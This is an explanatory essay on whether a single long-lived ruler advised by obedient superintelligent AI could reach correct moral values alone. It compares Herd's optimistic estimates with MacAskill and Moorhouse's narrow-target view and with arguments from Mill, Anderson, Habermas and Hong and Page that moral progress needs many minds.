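# Whether one long-lived ruler's moral reflection could replace many minds

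## The question and what it assumes

Moral reflection means revising one's values in response to arguments, facts and experience, and to make them more consistent. People have mostly done this with others, by arguing with neighbours, reading opponents and seeing strangers live by other rules. Each generation also dies and leaves the debate to children who grew up with different assumptions. Philosophers who study the long-term future, and more recently people who work on AI governance, have begun to ask whether one person with enough time and good enough advice could reflect without most of these influences.

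In this scenario, one person gains secure, lasting control of civilisation, and medicine keeps this ruler alive for centuries. Superintelligent AI systems, which are more capable than any human, obey the ruler and supply facts, arguments and criticism on request. No rival state, court, parliament or army can remove the ruler or force a change of course. The claim at issue is that the ruler's own reflection could produce the kind of moral change that has taken many minds in the past, such as the turn of opinion against slavery, and could continue that change to wherever it ought to end.

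Nobody has ever held power of this kind, but Herd (2026) argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that somebody might. He thinks it fairly likely that developers will build the first very powerful AI to follow the instructions of particular people, which could put one person or a small group in charge of it. He also points out that every past ruler aged, had rivals to fear and needed the labour of subjects, so history is only indirect evidence here.

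The question is narrower than whether anyone should rule in this way, because a ruler could reach excellent values and still have had no right to rule. *The value of moral diversity*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists separate objections to concentrated power: it is unfair, the routes to it are often illegitimate (a coup, for example), and those routes tend to favour bad people.

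The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictatorship could well reach a mostly-great future. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the same essay, MacAskill adds that some who think this way doubt that there are objective moral truths at all. These reports are anecdotal and give no count. The reasoning is probably that if almost anyone would come to see and want what is good under the right conditions, then so would whoever happens to rule. *Beyond Existential Risk*, another Forethought paper, argues against the broader view that any society that survives will very likely settle into a near-best form.

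### A narrow target

Whether the ruler succeeds depends on how good a future must be to count as success. In an essay in *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025), writing with Moorhouse, defines a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

The two philosophers define percentages of value using gambles. They set extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. A future is then worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. On this scale, the claim that most pleasant futures fall below 0.5 is a strong one. It implies that, for many futures that look wonderful, we should hope for the coin toss instead of a guarantee, and they admit that this is not intuitively obvious.

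They defend it all the same. Picture a hundred billion people who are happy and free, with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this common-sense utopia, and then look for ways in which it could still lose most of the value available:

- Its people might own digital minds as software and leave them far worse off than they could have been.
- They might stay near the Sun when filling other galaxies with good lives would be billions of times better.
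- They might have the wrong theory of what makes a life go well, and build a civilisation around it.

None of these mistakes need trouble the inhabitants, who would have no particular reason to look for them.

A toy model shows how one flaw can greatly reduce a future's value. Let that value be the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, only about 7% of the value at the 99.9th percentile, which is about 0.48.

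The model assumes the multiplication that produces this result, so it illustrates the claim more than it supports it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue from the structure of moral views. If value rises in proportion to resources without limit, a mostly-great future has to put nearly all the resources within reach to some very specific use. A view with a ceiling on value has almost the same implication if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, because humanity's contribution is too small for the ceiling to matter much. Someone who thinks that freedom and plenty are nearly all that matters will reject the premises and count many more futures as mostly great. The argument also leaves out moral views that do not rank every pair of futures.

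If the target is narrow, a kind and rich ruler will probably miss it, because the ruler must also get a string of hard questions right, including some nobody has thought of yet. Herd uses a lower standard. He calls a future good if the beings who live in it and many of the most thoughtful people alive now would approve of it. He allows that a ruler who kept a large part of the cosmos for pet projects might be "a moral tragedy compared to best outcomes". He and MacAskill could therefore agree on everything the ruler would do and still disagree about whether to call it a success.

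### What makes values correct

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Suppose one such truth is that a digital mind's pain matters as much as a human's. Then a ruler who still denies it after five hundred years of study is wrong, even if every subject and adviser denies it too.

Idealising subjectivism, as Carlsmith (2021) describes it in *On the limits of idealized values*, holds that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Suppose the ruler wants a galaxy full of statues of the ruler. The statues are a mistake by the ruler's own standard if that wish would fade once the ruler knew all the facts and had thought clearly about them for long enough, but not if it would survive.

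The rest of us may not care for statues, however long we reflect. For people who doubt that there are objective moral facts, MacAskill takes "correct" to mean the preferences that the person judging would have after some ideal process of reflection. A subjectivist therefore has to check both whether the ruler has reached the ruler's own idealised values and whether those match the values of the person judging. A ruler who still wants statues after ideal reflection can pass the first check and fail the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring such different starting points together, but that is a separate dispute.

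Carlsmith has some sympathy with idealising subjectivism but worries that it cannot supply an authoritative standard unless some strong empirical assumptions hold. One of his worries is indeterminacy, which is a serious problem here. In deciding how to idealise, the ruler has to choose how much weight to give first intuitions against simple theories, how to settle contradictions, and how far the idealised self may differ from the present one. If different choices lead the same ruler to different values, then "what this ruler would value on reflection" does not pick out a single set of values. Centuries of thought would lead the ruler to some values, but there might be no fact about whether they were the right ones.

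### Thought and power

Many minds may contribute arguments, evidence and criticism that no one person would have come up with, and they may also share power over the decision. The ruler might replace their thinking but not the sharing of power.

Suppose an AI adviser presents the best case yet made for protecting animals, and the ruler finds it interesting but does nothing. In a world with many powerholders (people with a real share of control over how the future's resources are used), a powerholder who found the case convincing could act on it with their own share or bargain with the others for better treatment of animals. Under a single ruler, other people who find it convincing can make a difference only by persuading the ruler.

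In practice the two are hard to separate, because people often need power to get their arguments heard. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill credit much of the progress against discrimination to groups who spoke up for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. A strike, for example, gives an employer more reason to listen than a pamphlet does. Forethought expects critics without power to face similar trouble in an AI-rich future. They may lack the AI labour to develop their ideas, they may hold back because they depend on the goodwill of the powerful, or the powerful may not take them seriously.

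People who share power can also overlook those who cannot or will not object. Chickens cannot protest, people who do not yet exist cannot complain, and developers could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never object. In such cases, many human powerholders may do no better than one, and a ruler whose advisers argued honestly for those overlooked might even do better than an electorate with no interest in the matter.

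### Five conditions

One ruler's moral reflection could replace many minds only if the ruler starts to reflect, uses a sound process, reaches correct values, wants to act on them, and makes no irreversible decisions before then.

Starting to reflect may be harder than it sounds. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of open-ended reflection on the good confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their wiser self as an unwelcome stranger. A commenter on Herd and cousin_it's debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), adds that comfort makes people complacent. In the commenter's view, people tend to take up the hard work of self-improvement when something in their lives feels wrong and distraction has stopped working, and a ruler with superintelligent servants need never run out of distractions. Both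 points are guesses about psychology, but the other four conditions matter only if the ruler begins to reflect.

A ruler who does begin reflecting may bias the process without noticing. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it but seldom whether it is mistaken. The ruler could likewise reflect for centuries after deciding in advance that no argument will change their religion or ideology. Even an honest process might lead to the wrong values if the ruler started with the wrong intuitions, so reaching correct values is a separate condition.

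The question also assumes that the ruler would be motivated to act on the results of moral reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask you to imagine buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, and they ask whether that would change how you spend the money today. Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief and motivation are connected. Internalists hold that anyone who judges an act wrong is to some degree averse to it, while externalists hold that someone can make that judgement and feel no aversion. Neither view guarantees that the ruler would act morally. If internalism is right, a ruler who likes the present arrangements has a motive to avoid finding out what morality requires. If externalism is right, the ruler may find out and carry on as before.

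The last condition has to hold the whole time. Lock-in is an early decision that later generations, or the ruler's later self, cannot undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the first wave of space settlement could capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available, possibly within years or decades if AI speeds up industry enough. A ruler who needed three centuries to grow wise might find that probes launched in the first decade had already claimed those resources for good. Herd thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to commit to a fixed path, since that would mean giving up freedom. This is fair for deliberate commitments, but a ruler can also lock something in by accident.

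The chance that all five conditions hold is the product of each one's chance given that the earlier ones hold. If each has a 70% chance, all five hold about 17% of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 59%, and even odds overall require about 87% each. These percentages are not estimates and show only that someone can be fairly optimistic about every step and still pessimistic about the whole. The steps also need not be equally hard. For example, a ruler humble enough to start reflecting is probably more likely than most to choose a sound process.

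Forethought has guessed at the numbers in a similar chain for people alive today. It puts the share with a strong enough commitment to doing good at 0.1–50%, the share of those with the right reflective process at 10–50%, and the share of those with the right starting intuitions at 1–100%. Multiplying these gives between one person in a million and one in four. The range is so wide mostly because little is known about these shares. It also doesn't account for how centuries of absolute power might improve or corrupt a ruler.

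### Three positions

Herd holds that secure power and an honest superintelligent adviser would make most people better over time, so a single ruler would probably end up with good values, perhaps near-optimal ones. MacAskill, in an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, disagrees. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral conception even after reflection, and that people with total power are less likely to reflect well because good reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. On a third view, moral progress does need disagreement, but the ruler could create it by having AI systems develop and defend rival values. Forethought's imagined "superreflectors" would do something similar, having their AIs make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones.

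## The case that one ruler could reach correct values

Long before anyone planned to build AI advisers, philosophers described a mind that could settle moral questions alone. In ideal observer theory, an act is right if a suitably perfect observer would approve of it. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, traces the idea to Adam Smith and Henry Sidgwick. Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, gave its best-known modern defence. The observer usually knows every non-moral fact, favours nobody, and feels how the matter looks to each person involved. The facts have to be non-moral because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right. Kawall (2013) explains that people judge badly because they believe false things, lack information, favour themselves and contradict themselves, so philosophers imagine an observer with none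 of these faults.

On this theory, the number of observers does not matter. Suppose someone who knew everything about slavery, and felt the slave's terror as vividly as the owner's comfort, would condemn it. Slavery is then wrong even in a country where every citizen approves of it, and a thousand more ideal observers would not make it more wrong. This assumes all ideal observers would agree. Firth wrote of how *any* ideal observer would react, but Thomas Carson later defended a version in which ideal observers can disagree, while Taliaferro argued that there is no reason to expect disagreement. If Carson is right, a ruler who became an ideal observer might reach only one of several equally ideal verdicts.

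Ideal observer theory explains what rightness is but gives no method for finding it, and no actual ruler starts out as an ideal observer. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) argues that people need only predict an ideal observer's reactions reliably, just as we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation ourselves. A ruler could ask a superintelligent adviser for such predictions. The ruler would also have some reason to listen, because it would be odd to go on condemning an act while believing that you would approve of it if you were better informed and less biased.

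Kawall is optimistic mostly about ordinary cases, such as torture, where well-informed people of good character already judge well. He accepts that we will get some complex cases wrong, and a near-best future depends on getting many of those right. Impartiality is also especially hard for someone who owns everything at stake. Kawall quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who thinks people cannot be relied on to notice their own biases and need to talk to others. He replies that a believer in ideal observers has every reason to use dialogue if it works. One ideal viewpoint may therefore be enough to define what is right, even if it takes many people to find it.

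### Better thinkers or more thinkers

Moral reflection may be limited more by the abilities of the human brain than by the number of people reflecting. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence* that Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that philosophy moves slowly because the human cortex is poorly suited to it. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all.

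If he is right, adding more people may not help much. Suppose solving some moral problem requires keeping twenty considerations in mind at once, and no human can manage more than seven. One better mind might then solve a problem that a billion people could not. People do get round such limits by writing things down and dividing up the work, as they have in physics, so adding people may still help, but it may be a poor substitute for greater ability.

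A better thinker could also resolve some disagreements. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an adviser that could forecast the consequences would end their dispute. It could also point out reasoning errors that people admit once they see them. Forethought expects that AI will let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each the equivalent of millions of years of thought, from different starting points. A ruler could then draw on far more thinking than all philosophers in history have done.

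The adviser is the better thinker in this argument, though, and could also serve a parliament or ten billion voters. Bostrom's speculation therefore removes, at most, a reason to think one ruler would be at a disadvantage. It gives no reason to prefer one ruler to many powerholders.

The ruler must also understand the adviser or be willing to defer to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would convince the priest after a million years of study might fail to do so in an afternoon. A ruler who lives for centuries has much more time to study such arguments, but has to choose to do so.

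### Goodwill, wealth and time

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence), Herd argues that an ordinary person in this position would do well. His argument requires very little of the ruler's character. He calls people basically good if they wish others more good than ill, which he thinks is true of the vast majority, including most of those whom others call psychopaths. He grants that powerful people are somewhat worse than average. His evidence comes from everyday life: most people look after their children and pets, and happy people, as far as he can see, almost never abuse those in their power.

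Herd thinks that weak goodwill is enough because generosity would cost such a ruler almost nothing. His example is late Russian serfdom, though he admits that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models. On his reading, most nobles were selfish but few were sadistic. They may have cared a little about their serfs, but freeing them would have impoverished the nobles, and even lowering their taxes would have made the nobles somewhat less comfortable. A ruler with AI labour could make every subject richer than a king at an expense the ruler would hardly notice.

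In a simple model, a ruler with enough resources could care only slightly about other people and still give them almost everything. Let the ruler's satisfaction be ln(*c*) + *ag*, where *c* is what the ruler consumes, *g* is what the ruler spends on others, and *a* is how much the ruler cares about them. One more unit of consumption adds about 1/*c* to satisfaction, and one more unit of giving adds *a*. The ruler therefore consumes until *c* reaches 1/*a* and gives away the rest. If *a* is one in a million and the ruler has a trillion units to spend, the ruler keeps a million units and gives away the other 99.9999%.

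The result depends on the ruler's selfish desires leveling off, and Forethought points out that some may never do so. Someone might want two thousand years of bliss exactly twice as much as one thousand, or want to collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to themselves. If the model includes a term *bs*, where *s* is the amount spent on shrines, and *b* is even slightly larger than *a*, the ruler spends everything beyond their own consumption on shrines and nothing on other people.

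Today's billionaires aren't an encouraging precedent either. By Forethought's estimate, they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. In his debate with cousin_it, Herd answers that even 1% of a vastly larger economy would give people more than they have ever had. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* contains a similar argument, that abundance could leave most people well off even under an extreme dictatorship. But cousin_it asks why the ruler would spend that share on existing people, when the ruler could create new creatures and prefer them.

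Dictators have caused enormous suffering, and Herd thinks much of it came from ignorance and incompetence. He cites a Soviet party chief who promised Khrushchev to triple his region's meat production. The chief had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in later years, and he killed himself in disgrace. Herd reckons that famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, although the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted. He attributes many other abuses to competition for resources, as when Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber.

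A capable adviser would remove the ruler's ignorance and incompetence, and the ruler would have no rivals. Herd adds that security would improve the ruler's character, and that a superintelligent adviser would probably flatter the ruler only if asked.

Leopold is an awkward example for Herd. As cousin_it notes, Leopold was good to Belgians, over whom he had much less power. In the Congo he had both more power and more to gain, so we cannot tell from his case which of them made him cruel. A commenter on Herd's essay calls the whole argument wishful thinking. The commenter says ordinary evil means being willing to hurt others for a small profit or pleasure, and these rulers were willing. Herd replies that profit no longer matters once AI can produce anything. That answers the concern about goods such as rubber, but a ruler may also want praise, sex or obedience from actual people, who may not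 want to give them. Herd expects that adulation would lose much of its appeal if the ruler had to enforce it.

The arguments so far don't require the ruler to make any moral progress. Herd also argues that the long-term outcome would probably depend on centuries of reflection, not on the ruler's initial values. He thinks things could still turn out well even if everyone had to celebrate a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour for a thousand years. He doubts that people can hold grudges for centuries, and thinks that most would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. He also expects that critics would call the ruler a tyrant and a buffoon, and that the ruler would almost certainly ask the AI whether the criticism had merit.

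Herd expects most people to end up with "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", meaning freedom and wellbeing for everyone, with a lot of resources set aside for the ruler's own projects. He bases this prediction on human drives and logic, and does not claim that this view is an objective moral truth.

In Herd's scenario, other people do much of the thinking. He expects the ruler to allow free speech, talk to other humans, and learn through the AI what the rest of civilisation has worked out. His essay therefore argues much more directly that one powerholder could be enough than that one thinker could be.

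### The estimates

Herd thinks that if one person gains control of superintelligent AI and keeps it for as long as they like, there is a 90–99% chance of good to very good outcomes. He estimates a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible ruler, and so of a horrible future, given the people most likely to gain that control. He also thinks there is a "substantial chance" of near-optimal outcomes but gives no figure for it.

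These figures are Herd's personal judgements, and he says his uncertainty is large. He had spent limited time on the topic, found almost no other close analysis of it, and considers his guesses as unreliable as the intuitions he is arguing against. He ends by calling the matter "far too uncertain to bet the future on". He would prefer that nobody built such AI until people had better plans and understanding, and he defends a single ruler mainly as an alternative to a world in which many rivals each have an AI that can invent new weapons.

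The two ranges together leave little or no room for futures that are neither good nor horrible. Herd thinks lasting mediocrity is unlikely because he finds it hard to imagine a ruler choosing a universe of suburbs or corporate boardrooms and never thinking of anything better. He admits this is "an awfully weak means of reasoning". The commenter on his debate with cousin_it, who thinks comfort makes people complacent, compares Herd's reasoning to that of a Christian who cannot imagine anyone choosing a godless future and never changing their mind.

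### Good and near-best

Herd estimates the chance of a future that would win wide approval. One of his examples of a fairly good future has everyone happy and traditional values locked in. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's standard, such a future has probably lost most of its potential value.

Someone can therefore be confident that the future will be good and still expect it to fall far short of the best. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from below 1% in his book *What We Owe the Future*. His current figure covers every kind of future, including those with many powerholders, but he could apply it to a single ruler and still accept both of Herd's ranges.

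The ruler's own projects are one source of the gap. If value rises in proportion to resources, and the ruler keeps 30% of the cosmos for projects of little value to anyone else, the future can have at most about 70% of its potential value, even if the rest goes to the best possible use. This is well short of the 90% required for a near-best future.

The rest of the resources may not go to the best use either. Herd imagines a ruler who, after reflection, does roughly what everyone would prefer. People today broadly agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks a good life is a pleasant one and someone who thinks it is one in which you get what you want would both cure malaria. But if they could redesign lives completely, the first might create something like unbroken bliss with hardly any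 desires, and the second might see very little good in it. A ruler who provides only what everyone agrees on will do a great deal of good, but will then have to stop where people disagree, possibly with most of the cosmos still to use.

A ruler can also gain approval by creating beings who will give it. Herd's standard partly prevents this, because it also requires the approval of thoughtful people alive now. But those people may have no settled view on questions they have barely considered. One risk Herd lists is that a basically good ruler fails to recognise that sentient AIs matter morally and never corrects the mistake, even though the ruler gains nothing from it.

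A kind and wealthy ruler who never reflects could still bring about a future that Herd would call good, but probably not a near-best one.

### Would the ruler ever ask?

The commenter on the debate doubts that a comfortable ruler would do this reflecting. The ruler would need a strong desire to leave their comfort zone and would have to keep choosing reflection over more enjoyable things. The ruler could instead ask the AI to make them wiser with as little hardship as possible. The commenter allows that this is possible but thinks it would never occur to most people to ask.

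A long life might make it likely that the ruler eventually asks for wisdom. If the chance of asking were one in ten thousand each day, the chance of never asking over three centuries would be only about one in 57,000. The commenter thinks Herd is relying on reasoning like this, and objects that the ruler might make some other request first. For example, a ruler who asked the AI to take away all feelings of doubt might never see a reason to ask for wisdom afterwards.

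If that can happen, the outcome depends on which request comes first. Let *p* be the daily chance that the ruler asks for wisdom, and *q* the daily chance of a request that permanently rules this out. If both chances stay constant, the request for wisdom comes first with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). The ruler succeeds half the time if the two requests are equally likely, and one time in ten if the second is nine times as likely as the first. Extra centuries don't change the relative odds, because they give the ruler more chances to make either request.

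Nobody knows what *p* and *q* would be. An adviser that warned the ruler before any irreversible change could make *q* much smaller, as long as the ruler listened. Herd thinks a ruler who blocked moral progress would probably stop eventually, "if only out of boredom or curiosity". But a ruler who can alter their own mind might have removed their boredom and curiosity.

The commenter also imagines a ruler who is three years old. The AI gives the child everything they ask for, and the child never faces a challenge or matures intellectually unless they ask to. The commenter doubts that this child would become even a fairly moral person and thinks the outcome would depend mostly on the child's whims. An adult with unlimited power might be just as unpredictable.

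Adults have an advantage over toddlers because they have changed their minds before, usually after mistakes and arguments, and have some idea of what becoming wiser would involve. But the ruler in this scenario has to grow far beyond an ordinary adult, and that kind of wisdom may be as hard for an adult to want as adulthood is for a toddler.

Herd replied to the commenter that he does not expect anyone to change their values. He thinks an average person's existing values, backed by great power and intelligence, would produce good things for people, animals and sentient AIs. In his view, the ruler need not care about correctness or consistency, and can just tell the AI to make life better for people, in as much detail as they like. He agreed that moral progress is not guaranteed. He guessed that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most sentient beings, but said such people are over-represented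 in positions of power, so he does not consider it safe to rely on a single ruler.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the future would be good. Even the three-year-old might tell the AI to be nice to everyone. But this defence abandons the essay's claim that reflection would improve the ruler's values, and a ruler whose values never change will have correct values only if they were correct from the start. If the ruler asks for better lives without giving details, the AI has to decide what "better" means, so a near-best future depends on whether the AI's values are correct.

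## The case that moral progress needs many minds

In a podcast interview, MacAskill argued against putting one person in charge because, when power becomes very concentrated, we lose some of the mechanisms that produce moral progress, such as people arguing with each other and having to defend their views in public. A ruler whom nobody can remove may still hear many arguments, but doesn't have to persuade anyone that their own views are right.

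The argument needs an explanation of how public debate improves people's values. In another interview, recorded with 80,000 Hours in February 2025, MacAskill mentioned the idea from deliberative democracy that people improve their moral positions by having to reason together, but said he had not looked into it. Other philosophers, from John Stuart Mill onwards, have described several ways in which other people correct our values. A ruler could do without some of these more easily than others.

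### Critics who believe what they say

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that we should want to hear opinions we are sure are wrong. The opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it assumes they cannot be mistaken. Mill thinks it is more often partly true, in which case it can supply the part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the opinion is false, people who never have to answer it end up repeating the true view as a slogan and forgetting the reasons for it.

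Mill thinks we have to hear arguments from people who believe them and will do their utmost for them, so on his view a good summary of the other side would not give a ruler the same benefit. A believer who loses an argument looks for a better one, but a teacher who thinks the view is mistaken tends to stop at the first version he can refute. Mill was thinking of human teachers, though, and a tireless AI adviser might not share this fault.

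One of Mill's examples is an absolute ruler, the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Mill describes him as just, tender-hearted and as well educated as anyone of his time, yet he persecuted the Christians. He sincerely thought their religion was false and feared that it would pull society apart. Mill concludes that nobody should trust their own judgement enough to silence others unless they think themselves wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius. Historians disagree about how much of the persecution the emperor ordered himself, and he had neither an AI to consult nor centuries in which to reconsider. But his goodwill, learning and supreme power did not prevent the persecution.

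Mill called the idea that truth always defeats persecution a pleasant falsehood. He thought the advantage of a true opinion was that different people would keep rediscovering it over the ages, until it reappeared at a time when it could survive. If a ruler hostile to the opinion lived for centuries, that time might not come.

### Other ways to live

Argument also has limits, because people often cannot tell what a way of life is like until somebody lives it. In chapter 3, Mill therefore asks society to leave room for "experiments of living". He thought Europe had kept improving because its nations, classes and individuals had followed many different paths, and he feared that conformity would halt its progress, as he believed had happened in China. This history is crude, but it is still plausible that people learn from how others live, since those who have watched their neighbours divorce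 or give up religion no longer have to guess at the consequences.

The neighbours can also be other countries. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that dictatorships have decayed partly because people could see how well others lived without a dictator, and that a world government would weaken this effect. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), an essay on an academic blog, criticises him for focusing on technology and neglecting institutions. The essay argues that a plurality of values does not require permanent war, so anyone who values plurality should study the practices and institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. Under a single ruler, people could live differently only as long as the ruler allowed it.

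MacAskill also mentions old utopian fiction, much of which now looks dystopian. He notes that in Thomas More's *Utopia*, there is wonderful abundance and every household owns two slaves. More was one of the cleverest people of his age and could design his society however he liked. Most readers who find the slavery appalling did not reach that view by being cleverer than More.

### How Britain turned against slavery

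The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has built a theory of moral progress on Mill's idea and applied it to the abolition of slavery. She asks how we can call abolition progress without assuming that our own side is right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes looking at how the change came about. If people changed their norms by learning something, we have a reason to think the new norms are better. She names reducing bias and experiments in living as two ways of learning.

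People can recognise some biases without settling the moral question, even though deciding who is biased can look like taking sides, since a planter could call the abolitionists biased. Nobody lets a defendant judge his own trial, whatever they think of the charge, and slaveholders had a similar conflict of interest because they lived off the practice they were judging.

Anderson's lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) takes its cases from Britain, where defenders of slavery in the late eighteenth century claimed that enslaved people in the Caribbean were contented and lived better than English labourers. They also claimed that Africans would not work without compulsion and that emancipation would end in massacre. Many of them probably believed this. An owner who asked enslaved people whether they were content would learn very little, because an honest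 answer could get them flogged, and his evidence got worse as his power over them grew.

Anderson (2015) finds that in the American debate over slavery, the Golden Rule and similar philosophical arguments largely failed on their own against biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. Defenders of slavery answered the Golden Rule by saying that a master should treat a slave as he would wish to be treated if he were a slave, which they took to mean kindly. An intelligent person with a comfortable life can keep producing replies like this indefinitely.

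In Britain, campaigners made the question much harder to avoid. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789 and toured the country with it. By 1792, several hundred thousand people had signed petitions against the slave trade, and many families had given up West Indian sugar. Parliament ended the trade in 1807 but left slavery in place in the colonies. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed an emancipation act less than two years later.

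Emancipation was itself an experiment in living. Planters had predicted a massacre, but none happened. Freed people worked, but many left the estates to farm plots of their own, and Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply. The planters thought this showed that the experiment had failed, though many freed people could now choose their work for the first time. A ruler who judged the experiment only by sugar output would have agreed with the planters. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of free labour were critical to how societies came to understand freedom. She thinks experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them.

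In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams similarly argues that social movements from abolitionism to #MeToo have been sources of moral inquiry as well as political action. The term "sexual harassment", for example, became common only after American women in the 1970s compared their experiences at work and found that they shared a problem. A philosopher who had never experienced it could have thought about justice for a long time without noticing that a concept was missing.

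The British case does not fit the theory perfectly. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that studies past movements for lessons about animal advocacy, reports that enslaved people played only a limited part in the British campaign up to 1807. Opponents of abolition brought up the threat of slave revolts far more often than its supporters did. A later uprising in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, eventually made British opinion friendlier to emancipation. So enslaved people seem to have mattered more after 1807 than before, when most of the campaigners were speaking for others.

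Historians also disagree about why Britain gave up slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it did so largely because slavery's economic importance had declined, and Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament ended it. If Williams is right, the moral argument contributed less to abolition than Anderson's account requires. Even if Anderson is right about the cause, the case shows only that many minds corrected an error that powerful people had failed to correct by themselves, not that no other method could have corrected it.

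### Justifying a rule to the people under it

Jürgen Habermas makes a stronger claim than Mill or Anderson. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse, meaning a discussion in which people give one another reasons and nobody uses force. He adds that the discussion has to actually take place, and that one person cannot carry it out in their head on behalf of the rest.

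He is arguing against John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains a procedure that a conscientious ruler could carry out alone. Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, sex, talents or religion. Behind this "veil of ignorance", everyone has the same information and reasons in the same way, so they have nothing to bargain over. Rawls says we can therefore treat the choice as if one person, picked at random, were making it.

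Habermas objects that anyone who reasons behind a veil of ignorance brings their own understanding of what people need. A ruler who has never realised that some people hate being looked after will, with kind intentions and complete impartiality, design a world where everyone is looked after too much. The ruler needs someone to object, ideally someone who would have to live in that world.

Habermas and Rawls argued about this in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1995. Rawls replied that his procedure is a device that you and I can use to work out our ideas. In his view, its results are fully justified only when citizens accept them after taking account of one another's arguments, and philosophers have no special authority in that debate. So Rawls, like Habermas, does not leave justification to a single thinker. But he is willing to propose principles for citizens to consider, while Habermas wants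 philosophy to describe the procedure and leave the principles to the participants.

If Habermas is right that a norm needs real discussion to be justified, a solitary ruler cannot justify one, however wise. Moral realists will probably reject this, because they think slavery was wrong before anybody discussed it. They can still accept the weaker claim that discussion is our best evidence of what other people need. The ruler could then manage without discussion if better evidence became available. Habermas's own wording leaves some room for this, since he asks what people *could* agree to, and a sufficiently good adviser might predict that.

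### A theorem about getting stuck

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give a mathematical version of the case for many minds. They imagine a set of possible solutions to a problem, each with a value *V*, and one best solution. A problem solver starts somewhere, looks for improvements in their own way, and stops when they can find no more. If a solver starts at *x*, call the stopping point *φ*(*x*). Hong and Page assume the following:

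- Solvers never make things worse, and searching again from where they stopped gets them no further. In symbols, *V*(*φ*(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*) and *φ*(*φ*(*x*)) = *φ*(*x*).
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever a solver stops short of the best solution, some other solver in the population can improve on it.
- One type of solver does better on average than all the others.

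Suppose four policies, A, B, C and D, are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ruth can get from A to C and from B to D, but she gets stuck at C. Omar cannot improve on A or B, but he can get from C to D. If all four starting points are equally likely, Ruth's average result is 3.5 and Omar's is 2.75, so Ruth is the better thinker. Ten people who think like Ruth still average 3.5, because they all get stuck at C, but Ruth and Omar together always reach D.

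The theorem generalises this example. In a very large pool of solvers drawn at random, with types allowed to repeat, the top performers will all be copies of the single best type, so they will all get stuck in the same places. A big enough group chosen at random will contain other types too, and will do better than the top performers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, though an extra assumption about *V* can repair the theorem. She mainly argued that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it compares many copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails, with a group that has enough kinds of solver to always succeed. She also objected to their computer simulation, in which random groups beat groups of the best performers. In her view, the simulation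 illustrates that randomness is useful in algorithms, which was already well known, and supports no conclusion about diverse groups of people.

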